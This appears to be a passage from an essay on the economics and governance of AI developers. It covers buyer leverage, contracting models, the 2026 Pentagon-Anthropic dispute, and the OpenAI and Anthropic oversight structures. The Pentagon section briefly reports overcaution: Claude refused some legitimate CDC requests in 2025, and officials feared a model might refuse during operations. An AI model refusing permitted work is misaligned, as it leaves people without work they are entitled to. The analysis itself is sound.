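Anthropic's five largest customers, which it did not name, accounted for about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and no customer accounted for more than 10%, according to the prospectus passages quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). In 2025, its two largest customers each accounted for 12% of revenue, as ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) reports. Revenue over the nine months was about $33 billion, so the five spent roughly $8 billion, or $1.7 billion each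 on average.

Buyers of this size could easily pay for a serious review. But at a β of 0.82, customers who account for at least 22% of sales have to react, so if each of the five brings in about 5%, all five would have to leave. They would still have to agree to do so, though that is easier for five companies than for the 11,900 customers that spend at least $100,000 a year.

Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, note that many customers could reduce or cancel their spending at any time. The practical obstacles to leaving are larger than the contractual ones. ITPro cites a survey of 500 American executives by Zapier, an automation company, in which 47% said their business would stop working properly if its main AI supplier shut off service tomorrow. A planned move would be less disruptive than a sudden shutdown, but a developer can still expect many customers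 to hesitate.

Buying from two developers at once makes the threat to leave more believable. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software company Avantra, told ITPro that he would manage the risk of depending on an AI supplier by doing his own monitoring and using multiple suppliers, "not with questionnaires". In the summer of 2026, Anthropic switched off its top models for everyone in response to an order to block foreign nationals from using them. Karstens said that teams that had planned for the loss of any supplier barely noticed.

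Amazon, Google and Microsoft could have even more influence than the five customers. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through their cloud marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). That averages 16% per cloud company, but no customer exceeds 10%, so the prospectus apparently counts the businesses that use Claude as customers, rather than the cloud companies. A cloud company could demand evidence of safety work on behalf of thousands of buyers who cannot demand it themselves.

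Amazon would have mixed reasons for boycotting Anthropic over a safety lapse. It owns about 9% of Anthropic, so a boycott that cut Anthropic's value by $100 billion would reduce the value of Amazon's stake by about $9 billion. Anthropic has also committed to spend $110 billion with Amazon by 2036. Yet all three cloud companies sell competing models and might welcome a reason to steer customers toward their own. Amazon might therefore overlook a serious lapse to protect its investment, or exaggerate a minor one to win sales.

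### A buyer that chooses its own oversight

In Vlassopoulos's model, customers decide only what to pay. In Warren's (2013) *Choosing among Contractor Ownership Types with Endogenously Incomplete Contracts*, a buyer can also spend money on closing loopholes, for instance by writing more detailed terms or inspecting the work. The paper is an unfinished draft that swaps two of its symbols partway through, but its main results are easy to check.

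The buyer first decides what share of the loopholes to close. For-profit and nonprofit sellers then bid for the contract, and competition pushes their prices down until they barely gain from winning. The winner can save money by finding a cheaper way to do the same work or by exploiting the remaining loopholes. Each dollar saved through a loophole costs the buyer h dollars, where h is the harm parameter. A nonprofit values a saved dollar at only δ, so it puts less effort into both kinds of saving than a for-profit does.

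The table shows a single deal with h = 2.5 and δ = 0.5, in millions of dollars. The price cut is how far competition pushes the price below the basic cost of the work. The table omits the cost of closing loopholes because it is the same for both sellers.

| Loopholes closed | For-profit: price cut | For-profit: harm | For-profit: net | Nonprofit: price cut | Nonprofit: harm | Nonprofit: net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
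| None | 16 | 40 | −24 | 8 | 20 | −12 |
| Half | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Three-quarters | 8.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 4.25 | 1.25 | 3 |

The buyer prefers the nonprofit only if fewer than half the loopholes are closed. With most of them closed, the for-profit's stronger drive to save money goes mainly into honest savings. If d is the share closed, the buyer prefers the nonprofit when

(1 − d)² > 1/(2h − 1)

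At h = 2.5, the right side is one-quarter, which gives the cut-off of one-half. If h is 1 or less, the buyer prefers the for-profit even with every loophole open.

So far, more harm always favors the nonprofit. That is no longer always true when the buyer chooses how many loopholes to close. Suppose closing all of them costs 36 million and closing half costs 9 million, because the last ones are the hardest to close. The net result below includes this cost.

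| Harm per dollar saved (h) | For-profit: loopholes closed | For-profit: net | Nonprofit: loopholes closed | Nonprofit: net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 1.5 | 10% | 0.4 |
| 5 | 67% | −16 | 50% | −14 |
| 20 | 90% | −24.3 | 81% | −25.3 |

When gaming does little harm, the buyer prefers the seller that saves the most. When gaming does enormous harm, the buyer closes nearly every loophole no matter who wins the contract, so it again prefers the seller that is better at honest savings. The buyer prefers the nonprofit only when gaming does enough harm to matter but not enough to justify the cost of thorough oversight.

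In the example, Warren's formula puts this middle range between about 1.6 and 5. But the formula compares the for-profit only with a nonprofit that values a dollar almost as highly. For a nonprofit with δ = 0.5, the range widens to about 1.3 to 13.

A large buyer has less reason than a small one to choose a nonprofit. If the buyer in the example bought twice as much and oversight still cost 36 million, it would prefer the for-profit at every level of harm. A small firm that cannot afford oversight would have more reason to look for a nonprofit.

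Repeated dealing strengthens the case for the for-profit. The buyer can pay a small premium and take its business elsewhere if the seller exploits a loophole. With β at 0.82, h at 2.5 and no loopholes closed, the buyer gains 6.2 million with a for-profit and 3.1 million with a nonprofit. In a single deal, it would lose 24 million with the for-profit and 12 million with the nonprofit. The for-profit is more tempted to cheat and so needs a larger premium, but its honest savings more than cover it. Warren shows that the buyer prefers a for-profit whenever β is above 0.5, whatever the harm and however many loopholes it closes.

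That result assumes that the buyer sees any gaming after each deal. If the buyer detects gaming only with probability p, the threshold for β in this example rises from 0.5 to 1/(1 + p). At a β of 0.82, the nonprofit is again the better choice if the buyer leaves the loopholes open and catches less than 22% of the gaming. A buyer that wants to rely on a for-profit's reputation therefore benefits greatly from a right to inspect. The harm parameter counts only harm to the buyer, so even a very powerful buyer has no reason in this model to close loopholes that endanger only other people.

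### What the US government buys from nonprofits

Warren left the section for evidence blank, but Thornton and Lecy (2019) later studied the same kind of choice in *Good Enough for Government Work?*, using federal procurement data to see when American agencies hire nonprofits. Agencies used nonprofits more for complex contracts, which are harder to write completely, and for work that required investments of little value to other customers, which make it harder for either side to walk away.

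Agencies can also deal with vague contracts by paying a contractor's costs plus a fee. This removes much of the reason to skimp, but it gives the contractor a reason to run up costs. Thornton and Lecy found that agencies used such contracts less when the work required specialized investments, the opposite of their pattern with nonprofits. Thornton and Lecy say this supports the idea that agencies use nonprofits to cope with incomplete contracts without encouraging inflated bills.

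The link with complexity fits Warren's prediction that nonprofits become more attractive as complete contracts become more expensive. But nonprofits are relatively rare in federal procurement, which is what Warren's model would predict for a patient buyer with its own inspectors. Their rarity could equally mean that few nonprofits sell what the government needs. The results show which suppliers agencies chose, not whether the nonprofits did better work.

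### When business buyers do some of the safety work

Large buyers can also improve a model themselves. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, the AI provider pays for safety training first and then bargains separately with each business customer over the fee. The customers add their own training and compete with one another for consumers.

Competition among the businesses that buy AI makes them spend more on safety than would maximize their industry's total profit. If one travel agency's chatbot makes fewer costly mistakes, the agency can take business from its rivals. The rivals respond by improving their own chatbots, and each agency loses much of what it gained. Consumers still benefit from the improvements.

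The provider may spend too little on training, because it pays before the bargaining starts and gets only part of the benefit back in fees. Suppose 10 million dollars of extra training would save the agencies 15 million. If bargaining gives the provider half of that, it would collect 7.5 million, less than the training costs, so it does not do the training. A few powerful buyers could therefore reduce the provider's incentive to invest even further by pushing fees down.

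Customers' own training only partly fills the gap. Their data suits their business, so in the model it is more effective than the provider's general data. If a customer needed only the square root of the number of examples the provider needs, a thousand of its own would do as much as a million general ones. But each customer's training helps only that customer, rather than all of them at once as the provider's does.

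The paper covers everyday errors such as bad legal advice and explicitly leaves out catastrophes. No travel agency can guard the provider's model weights or monitor the agents in the provider's offices. A legal minimum for safety raises investment in the model, although a strict one reduces profits and could drive the provider out of the market.

### When a large buyer wants fewer restrictions

All these buyers want at least some of the safety work they pay for. In 2026 the Pentagon used its power as a buyer against two restrictions that Anthropic considered essential.

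American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

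On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it did not, he said, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later observed that the first threat implied that Claude was a danger to national security, while the second implied that it was essential to national security.

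Dario Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic was formally designated a supply chain risk on March 3. The government normally reserves that label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

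Anthropic mainly argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that giving up its limits on these uses would betray its founding purpose. Amodei acknowledged that the military makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

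The Pentagon objected to a private company holding a veto over lawful operations. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Pentagon feared people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC in November that the military's supply chain consists of weapons developers, so a product they cannot use for weapons puts that supply chain at risk. Michael said Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which would be broader than the two limits at the center of the negotiations.

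The fear of refusals had some basis. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The two restrictions in dispute were written terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic also could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it had to trust the Pentagon to comply.

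### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In April the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., declined to suspend one of the designations while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

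The California court ruled for Anthropic on August 27. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. It also noted that Pentagon officials had kept negotiating after the ban, writing "we are very close here". The court agreed that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes, but found the wider punishment unlawful.

On September 25, the Washington court upheld the other designation, two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might manipulate a product. The majority did not require bad intent. It also concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public statements, had prompted the designation.

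On October 13, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the California injunction blocks the broader ban, but the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its own contracts. Contractors have to remove it only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

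### Where the Pentagon's leverage came from

The Pentagon's own purchases gave it little power over Anthropic. A contract worth at most $100 million a year would have been about 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The larger threat was that the government could make other customers leave. Anthropic told the Washington court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. An ordinary company can withdraw only its own spending, but a government can threaten other sales too, so its share of a developer's sales is a poor guide to its power over that developer.

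The Pentagon was also slow to leave, which somewhat weakens the threat of leaving. It used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, and set September 30 as its deadline for ending all work with Anthropic. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked migration that was still under way on September 11. In November Michael said that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

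In the repeated version of the bank example, the founder chooses the quality q at which c′(q) = b + m. If a buyer dislikes a restriction, m is negative, because the buyer pays less for a product that includes it. If b is 1 and m is −1, the founder's best choice is to drop the restriction. Repeat business therefore encourages the founder to maintain hidden quality that buyers want, but discourages protections that they dislike.

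A developer that offers everyone the same terms has to balance its buyers' competing preferences. Suppose one large buyer would pay 10 less for each unit of a restriction, while all the others would pay 1 more. With b at 1, the developer keeps some of the restriction as long as the large buyer accounts for less than about 18% of sales. Offering one customer separate terms, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon, can limit the damage to everyone else's protections.

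Anthropic could afford to refuse partly because it had many other customers. Its revenue kept growing, and it went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, though these figures don't show how much business it lost over the dispute. A developer that earned a third of its revenue from the Pentagon would have found it much harder to refuse. Scholars disagree about what else explains the refusal. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026) points to the company's governance, while Goldblatt, in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, credits its leaders' conviction.

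Rival suppliers gave the Pentagon more bargaining power. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns. Yet OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If that is accurate, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that sound much like the ones it punished Anthropic for keeping. The wording may differ in ways that matter, or the government may have objected as much to Anthropic's public stance as to its terms, as the California court concluded.

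The same administration is asking developers for more safety checks in other areas. On December 3 it met with Anthropic and the other signers of the White House accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the year. This is consistent with the Pentagon's position in its dispute with Anthropic, because an auditor checks whether a model does things its developer did not intend, while the dispute was about what a customer may deliberately do with the model.

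## Whether mission goals and legal form hold under pressure

Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms, which some scholars credit to its governance and others to its leaders' conviction. These explanations are hard to tell apart while the people who designed the governance still run the company. Economic models can distinguish them because they represent a founder's own concern for quality (b) separately from the company's legal form.

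### What a founder's concern adds

In a one-off sale, a founder who cares more delivers more hidden quality under either legal form. But in Vlassopoulos's model of repeated sales, this concern can make a for-profit's best promise harder to keep. The table shows this for the bank example at m = 20, where the gain from cheating (B) is always 200.

| Founder's concern (b) | Best quality | Loss from punishment (L) | β needed for best quality | Best credible quality at β = 0.5 |
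|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 194.5 | 0.507 | 20.7 |
| 5 | 25 | 182.5 | 0.523 | 24.1 |
| 10 | 30 | 145 | 0.580 | 26.7 |

A founder caught cheating here comes back as a nonprofit. This is a weaker punishment for founders who care a lot, because they get more out of running a nonprofit. They can still credibly promise better quality at the same β of 0.5, so the weaker punishment is no reason to avoid them. To promise quality 21, a founder with b = 5 needs a β of only 0.42, compared with 0.507 for a founder with b = 1.

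In Choi's model, where customers see only noisy results, they don't need to boycott a developer after an unlucky year if they know its founder cares enough about safety. The developer in that example saves 10 million dollars a year by skimping, so a founder who is bothered by carelessness as much as by losing 10 million takes care without the threat of a boycott. A nonprofit founder values the saving at only 2 million, so a fifth as much concern is enough. Real customers have to guess how much a founder cares, because an indifferent founder can also claim to care.

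### Staff who share the mission

Employees do most of the safety work, so their concern matters too. Besley and Ghatak showed in 2005 that workers try harder when they share their employer's mission. Vlassopoulos (2015), in *Putting a Foot in the Door*, assumes that workers take some useful but unobservable actions only if they believe in the mission. For example, an AI researcher might rerun a test because its result looked too good, and no manager would know if she hadn't.

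Employers can cheat such people. In Vlassopoulos's model, volunteers work because they expect a paid job later, but a manager can break that promise and recruit new volunteers instead. Suppose breaking the promise gains a for-profit manager $10 now and costs $8 in each later year. To a nonprofit manager who values a dollar at 50 cents, the gain is worth $5 and the yearly loss $4, so both managers need a β of at least 0.56 to keep the promise.

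If cheating also makes the service worse, and both managers mind this as much as losing 2 a year, the for-profit manager needs a β of 0.5 and the nonprofit manager only 0.45. The nonprofit form makes promises to staff more believable only if the manager cares about the work.

Leading AI developers pay their researchers well and hardly depend on volunteers. But a researcher who joins a company for its safety mission relies, as a volunteer would, on an unwritten promise that the company will pursue that mission, and she can quit if the company breaks it. If she owns a lot of the company's stock, she has a reason to tolerate more before quitting.

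### How OpenAI's promise changed

The case for nonprofit form assumes that a nonprofit cannot easily turn into a for-profit once customers trust it. OpenAI has tested this assumption.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, its founding certificate committed it to technology that benefits the public and to open sharing "when applicable". OpenAI's early mission statement said its work was unconstrained by any need to make money.

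Donations were not enough to pay for advanced AI. In 2019, to take $1 billion from Microsoft, the directors moved the business and its staff into a for-profit subsidiary that they still controlled. They capped investors' returns at up to 100 times the money invested and advised investors to think of the money "in the spirit of a donation". Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, find that the directors appear to have had an obligation only to the nonprofit's mission.

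### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They told Microsoft, which held 49% of the subsidiary, only minutes beforehand. OpenAI's strategy chief objected that the board could not have a duty to let the company die. One director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission.

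After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Microsoft offered jobs to him and his colleagues, and 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow him there unless the board resigned. Five days after the dismissal, the board agreed to bring him back. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. Several prominent researchers with a reputation for caution later left the company.

*Amoral Drift* argues that OpenAI had protected its board from ordinary shareholders but not from employees and Microsoft. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders" because they owned large stakes in future profits and also supplied things OpenAI could not do without. Sam Altman's dismissal endangered a planned sale of employees' shares. The sale closed in February 2024 and valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

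Employees may have acted not only for money but also because they trusted Altman or thought the board had behaved badly. It is also unclear how much the directors acted out of concern for safety. Reports describe worries about Altman's haste and secrecy, but personal conflicts may have played a part. The directors had full legal control but could not use it, because employees could resign and OpenAI ran on Microsoft's computers.

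### What two attorneys general preserved

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to leave the nonprofit with a large stake in the company but no control over it. Fried and Reiter report that SoftBank, an investor, had made new funding conditional on ending the profit cap. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware had to approve any change in the nonprofit's control. In May 2025, after talking to them, OpenAI dropped its plan to end that control. The final version, in October 2025, ended the cap and left the nonprofit in control with a 26% stake.

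Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions the attorneys general obtained. The nonprofit's safety committee can stop a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and the committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board. Shareholders cannot hold directors liable for putting the mission ahead of profit in safety decisions.

The law therefore slowed and limited the conversion but did not prevent it. Investors won the right to unlimited returns, while the nonprofit kept control that OpenAI had planned to take away. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that OpenAI might well ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure hurt the price of a public share sale.

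Elon Musk, an early funder, separately sued OpenAI, alleging that it had betrayed its nonprofit mission by working with Microsoft. A federal jury ruled against him on May 18, 2026. A lawsuit can fail for many reasons, so the verdict is weak evidence that OpenAI kept its promises. The verdict also does not release OpenAI from its agreements with the attorneys general.

### A safety committee without visible staff

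OpenAI's safety committee does use its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at Musk's trial that the committee's requests for more data had held up releases many times, in addition to the two delays it formally requested. He said the company had not pushed back.

Not For Private Gain still doubted in September 2026 that the committee could oversee OpenAI properly. The committee's members are part-time directors, and there was no public sign that the Foundation had hired anyone to help them. Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had agreed to name a second such director within a year, but had not done so after ten months. It had added two people to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

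Part-time directors without staff have to rely on managers for most of their information, so they are only somewhat better informed than customers. On June 27, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to one of its tests but advised that they did not have to stop it. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee.

OpenAI also classed its model Astra as a critical cyber risk before writing the safeguards that its Preparedness Framework was supposed to contain for that level. It paused some training and testing, and promised to update the framework. The committee may have pushed for this, and may have help that outsiders don't know about. OpenAI could clear up much of the doubt in the annual public report that the agreements require.

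### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and started a for-profit company with its own mission. Because Anthropic had never been a nonprofit, no attorney general could insist that the mission control the company, and the founders chose to create that control themselves. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five independent members who serve one-year terms and choose their successors.

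The trust gained board seats in stages and can now elect four of the seven directors. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but the board can. Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, the trust has no veto over safety decisions.

The trust's right to a majority does not guarantee one in every vote. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported in October, before the share sale, that one of the four board seats the trust fills was vacant. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. If he and the other two shareholder-elected directors had opposed a delay that the trust's directors wanted, the trust's directors would have lost. The trust could have prevented this by filling the vacant seat.

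thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. Its chair, Neil Buddy Shah, comes from global health. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are the head of the drug maker Novartis and a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* They may be good at asking hard questions, but like OpenAI's committee they would need expert help to judge the answers.

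### Who can remove the trust

Anthropic's lawyers designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that a large enough majority of shareholders could change its terms without the trustees' consent. The required majority would grow over time, they explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). AI Lab Watch objected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Fried and Reiter call the same rule a "kill switch" and consider it a strength, because they expect it to deter trustees from going too far.

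Public investors now have much less power to dissolve the trust. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, dissolving it takes the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights. Any one founder can therefore block it. Investors cannot do it alone, so the headline of Gioino's June article no longer fits.

If each founder had an 80% chance of agreeing to dissolve the trust and they decided independently, all seven would agree only 21% of the time. But they have worked together for years and would surely discuss it first, so the real chance could be much closer to 80%.

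The trust is supposed to be a check on the founders, yet the founders can help abolish it. Roberto Tallarita told NPR that if the trustees wanted to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests, the founders and employees could join forces to take away the trustees' power.

Anthropic's founders and employees own a great deal of stock, but many have promised to give some of it away. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Employees' special votes on certain matters are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged, thezvi reports. People who have given up their own gains may be less tempted by profit, but they may also want the shares to be worth as much as possible for the charities.

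On most other matters, only four of the seven founders need to agree on how to cast the group's 50.1% of the votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* explains.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its public share sale in November 2026 and another $26 billion privately. Its prospectus refers 42 times to the "Company Purpose" of developing advanced AI for humanity's benefit, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. The prospectus also includes the disclaimer "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose".

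Anthropic also warned investors that its mission might lead it to delay or abandon business opportunities, and that its decisions might conflict even with their long-term financial interests. These warnings leave managers free to follow the mission or neglect it. Investors will have trouble claiming surprise if Anthropic delays a model, and those who bought shares because of the mission will also have trouble suing if Anthropic neglects it.

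thezvi thinks the prospectus plays down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, and reads it as saying that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does. Dario Amodei was much firmer on the day the shares began trading. He said that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe, and would bend to neither business nor political pressure. A customer who wants to hold the company to this has only its reputation to rely on, since a speech at a stock exchange is not a contract.

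### Who could take a director to court

Both companies are public benefit corporations, which lets their directors sacrifice profit but hardly ever requires them to. Fried and Reiter explain that neither Delaware's statute nor its courts have specified how directors should weigh profit against the mission. A director who is informed and has no personal conflict of interest is legally protected if a sensible person could have made the same decision. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and at an unlisted company they need at least 2% of the shares, worth $25 billion at OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation.

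*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adds that directors of ordinary companies already have almost as much freedom as directors of public benefit corporations, because courts rarely second-guess careful business decisions. Public benefit status may still matter to a director who wants to put safety first and is afraid of being sued, but it does little to make an unwilling director do so.

OpenAI's rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions is stricter than Anthropic's, which always lets directors consider profit. Public officials can enforce OpenAI's rule. Anthropic's advisers say the company and large, long-standing shareholders can enforce the terms of its trust. *Amoral Drift* doubts that this protects safety, because shareholders are unlikely to sue trustees for allowing something dangerous but profitable.

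| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects the board | The Foundation elects every director | The trust elects four of seven |
| What counts in safety decisions | The mission only | The mission, profit and other people affected |
| Stake in profits | Foundation: 26% in October 2025 | Trust: none |
| Who can dissolve the arrangement | Investors cannot do so alone | All seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders |
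| Who can enforce it | Two attorneys general | The company and its shareholders |

In law, OpenAI has made the stronger commitment, though the attorneys general may lack the time or political support to enforce it.

### Drift toward profit

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the way public companies gradually give up their social goals. Suppose a buyer offers to take over a careful company and run it carelessly for more profit. A small shareholder would gain $1,000 by accepting, and would pay $10,000 to keep the company careful. But if her shares have only a one-in-10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, refusing is worth only about $1 to her, so she and thousands of shareholders like her will sell. Managers who want to keep their jobs will therefore make the company less careful before any buyer appears.

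This cannot easily happen at Anthropic while the founders hold 50.1% of the votes. Pressure from employees is more likely. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in stock, according to NPR. That averages about $44 million each, or at most about $17 million if the total includes the founders' shares. For someone with $17 million in stock, a delay that lowered the share price by 10% would cost $1.7 million.

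Wealth could also make employees more independent. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. A researcher who has already sold $1.7 million of stock can afford to resign over a bad decision, which was harder when all the stock was locked up. Nobody yet knows which effect is stronger.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests tying employees' stock awards to safety results, preferably with an outside body judging them. But such awards usually pay out after about three years, and some dangers may take longer to appear. A company could also sell bonds that it need not repay if it meets its safety goals, and use the money to pay staff in cash instead of stock, although few investors would buy such bonds, according to the chapter.

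### Guardians who go too far

Fried and Reiter worry about the opposite danger, that people appointed to protect a mission will do too much. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission.

In 2021, over Unilever's objections, those directors announced that they would not renew the license of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed. Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value over the following months, though share prices fall for many reasons. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. The directors' decision had harmed investors and led to the opposite of what the directors wanted.

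Fried and Reiter think the same thing happened at OpenAI in 2023, when the directors tried to remove Altman and lost their own seats. They conclude that guardians whom investors cannot remove are risky, and predict that few companies will copy the arrangement. Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

They found only three companies with this kind of conflict between investors and guardians, which is very few to learn from. The two failures may also have resulted more from tactics than from structure. OpenAI's directors surprised their largest investor and their employees. A board that had prepared its case might have kept enough support to succeed.

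Fried and Reiter acknowledge that their remedy also has a drawback, because guardians who fear removal are more likely to do too little. They made this argument before the final terms of Anthropic's share sale, under which guardians mainly have to fear the founders. Those terms protect investors less against an overzealous trust than Fried and Reiter expected, and they give the trust less power over the founders than a truly independent body would have.

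### What foundation-owned companies show

Supporters of mission control can point to European companies that foundations have owned for decades. *Amoral Drift* summarizes research that finds such companies relatively profitable and suggests that foundation ownership can reduce short-term pressure or preserve a mission. Such ownership seems to work better if the foundation's directors keep some distance from the company's managers but feel like owners.

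Neither AI company clearly meets both conditions. OpenAI's two boards have almost the same members, so there is little separation between them. Anthropic's trustees are separate from its managers, but they serve one-year terms and have no financial stake, so they may not feel like owners.

Fried and Reiter object that the famous examples don't show whether a mission holds when it conflicts with profit. The trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey uses the company's profits to pay for a school. The foundation behind Novo Nordisk funds medical research. Both need their companies to make money, so their missions seldom conflict with investors' interests. A foundation that wanted Hershey to sell less chocolate would be a closer comparison to an AI developer with a safety mission.

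But the OpenAI Foundation resembles these examples more than its mission suggests, because its wealth depends on OpenAI's value. Fried and Reiter concede that this may make the Foundation's directors less willing to sacrifice profit. The resemblance could help the arrangement last but make it less useful for safety.

### What depends on the people

Anthropic's current leaders are the best evidence for the view that conviction matters more than legal form. They held back Mythos and refused the Pentagon. Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley told NPR that agreement between the founders and the trust helped with the Mythos delay, but added that the delay came when they felt they were ahead of their rivals.

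The same leaders weakened another commitment. Anthropic used to pause work on a model it might class as dangerous. In February 2026 it said it would stop doing so if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. The founders and the trust were still in place, so neither the founders' convictions nor the company's legal form preserved the original pledge under competitive pressure. Amodei and his colleagues may sincerely believe that a pause by one company achieves little, and the models of racing partly support that view. But customers who relied on the pledge have less protection than before.

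A company also loses conviction when the people who hold it leave. The founders' 50.1% vote ends about three years after the number of founders still at the company falls below three, according to the L.A. Times. The board will then split into three groups elected in different years, so shareholders will need longer to replace it. Trustees whom nobody can name today will choose most of its members. Fried told Gioino that a governance structure has to work under successors who are less agreeable than the people in charge now. At Ben & Jerry's, the arrangement held for about two decades before a later group of directors broke with Unilever.
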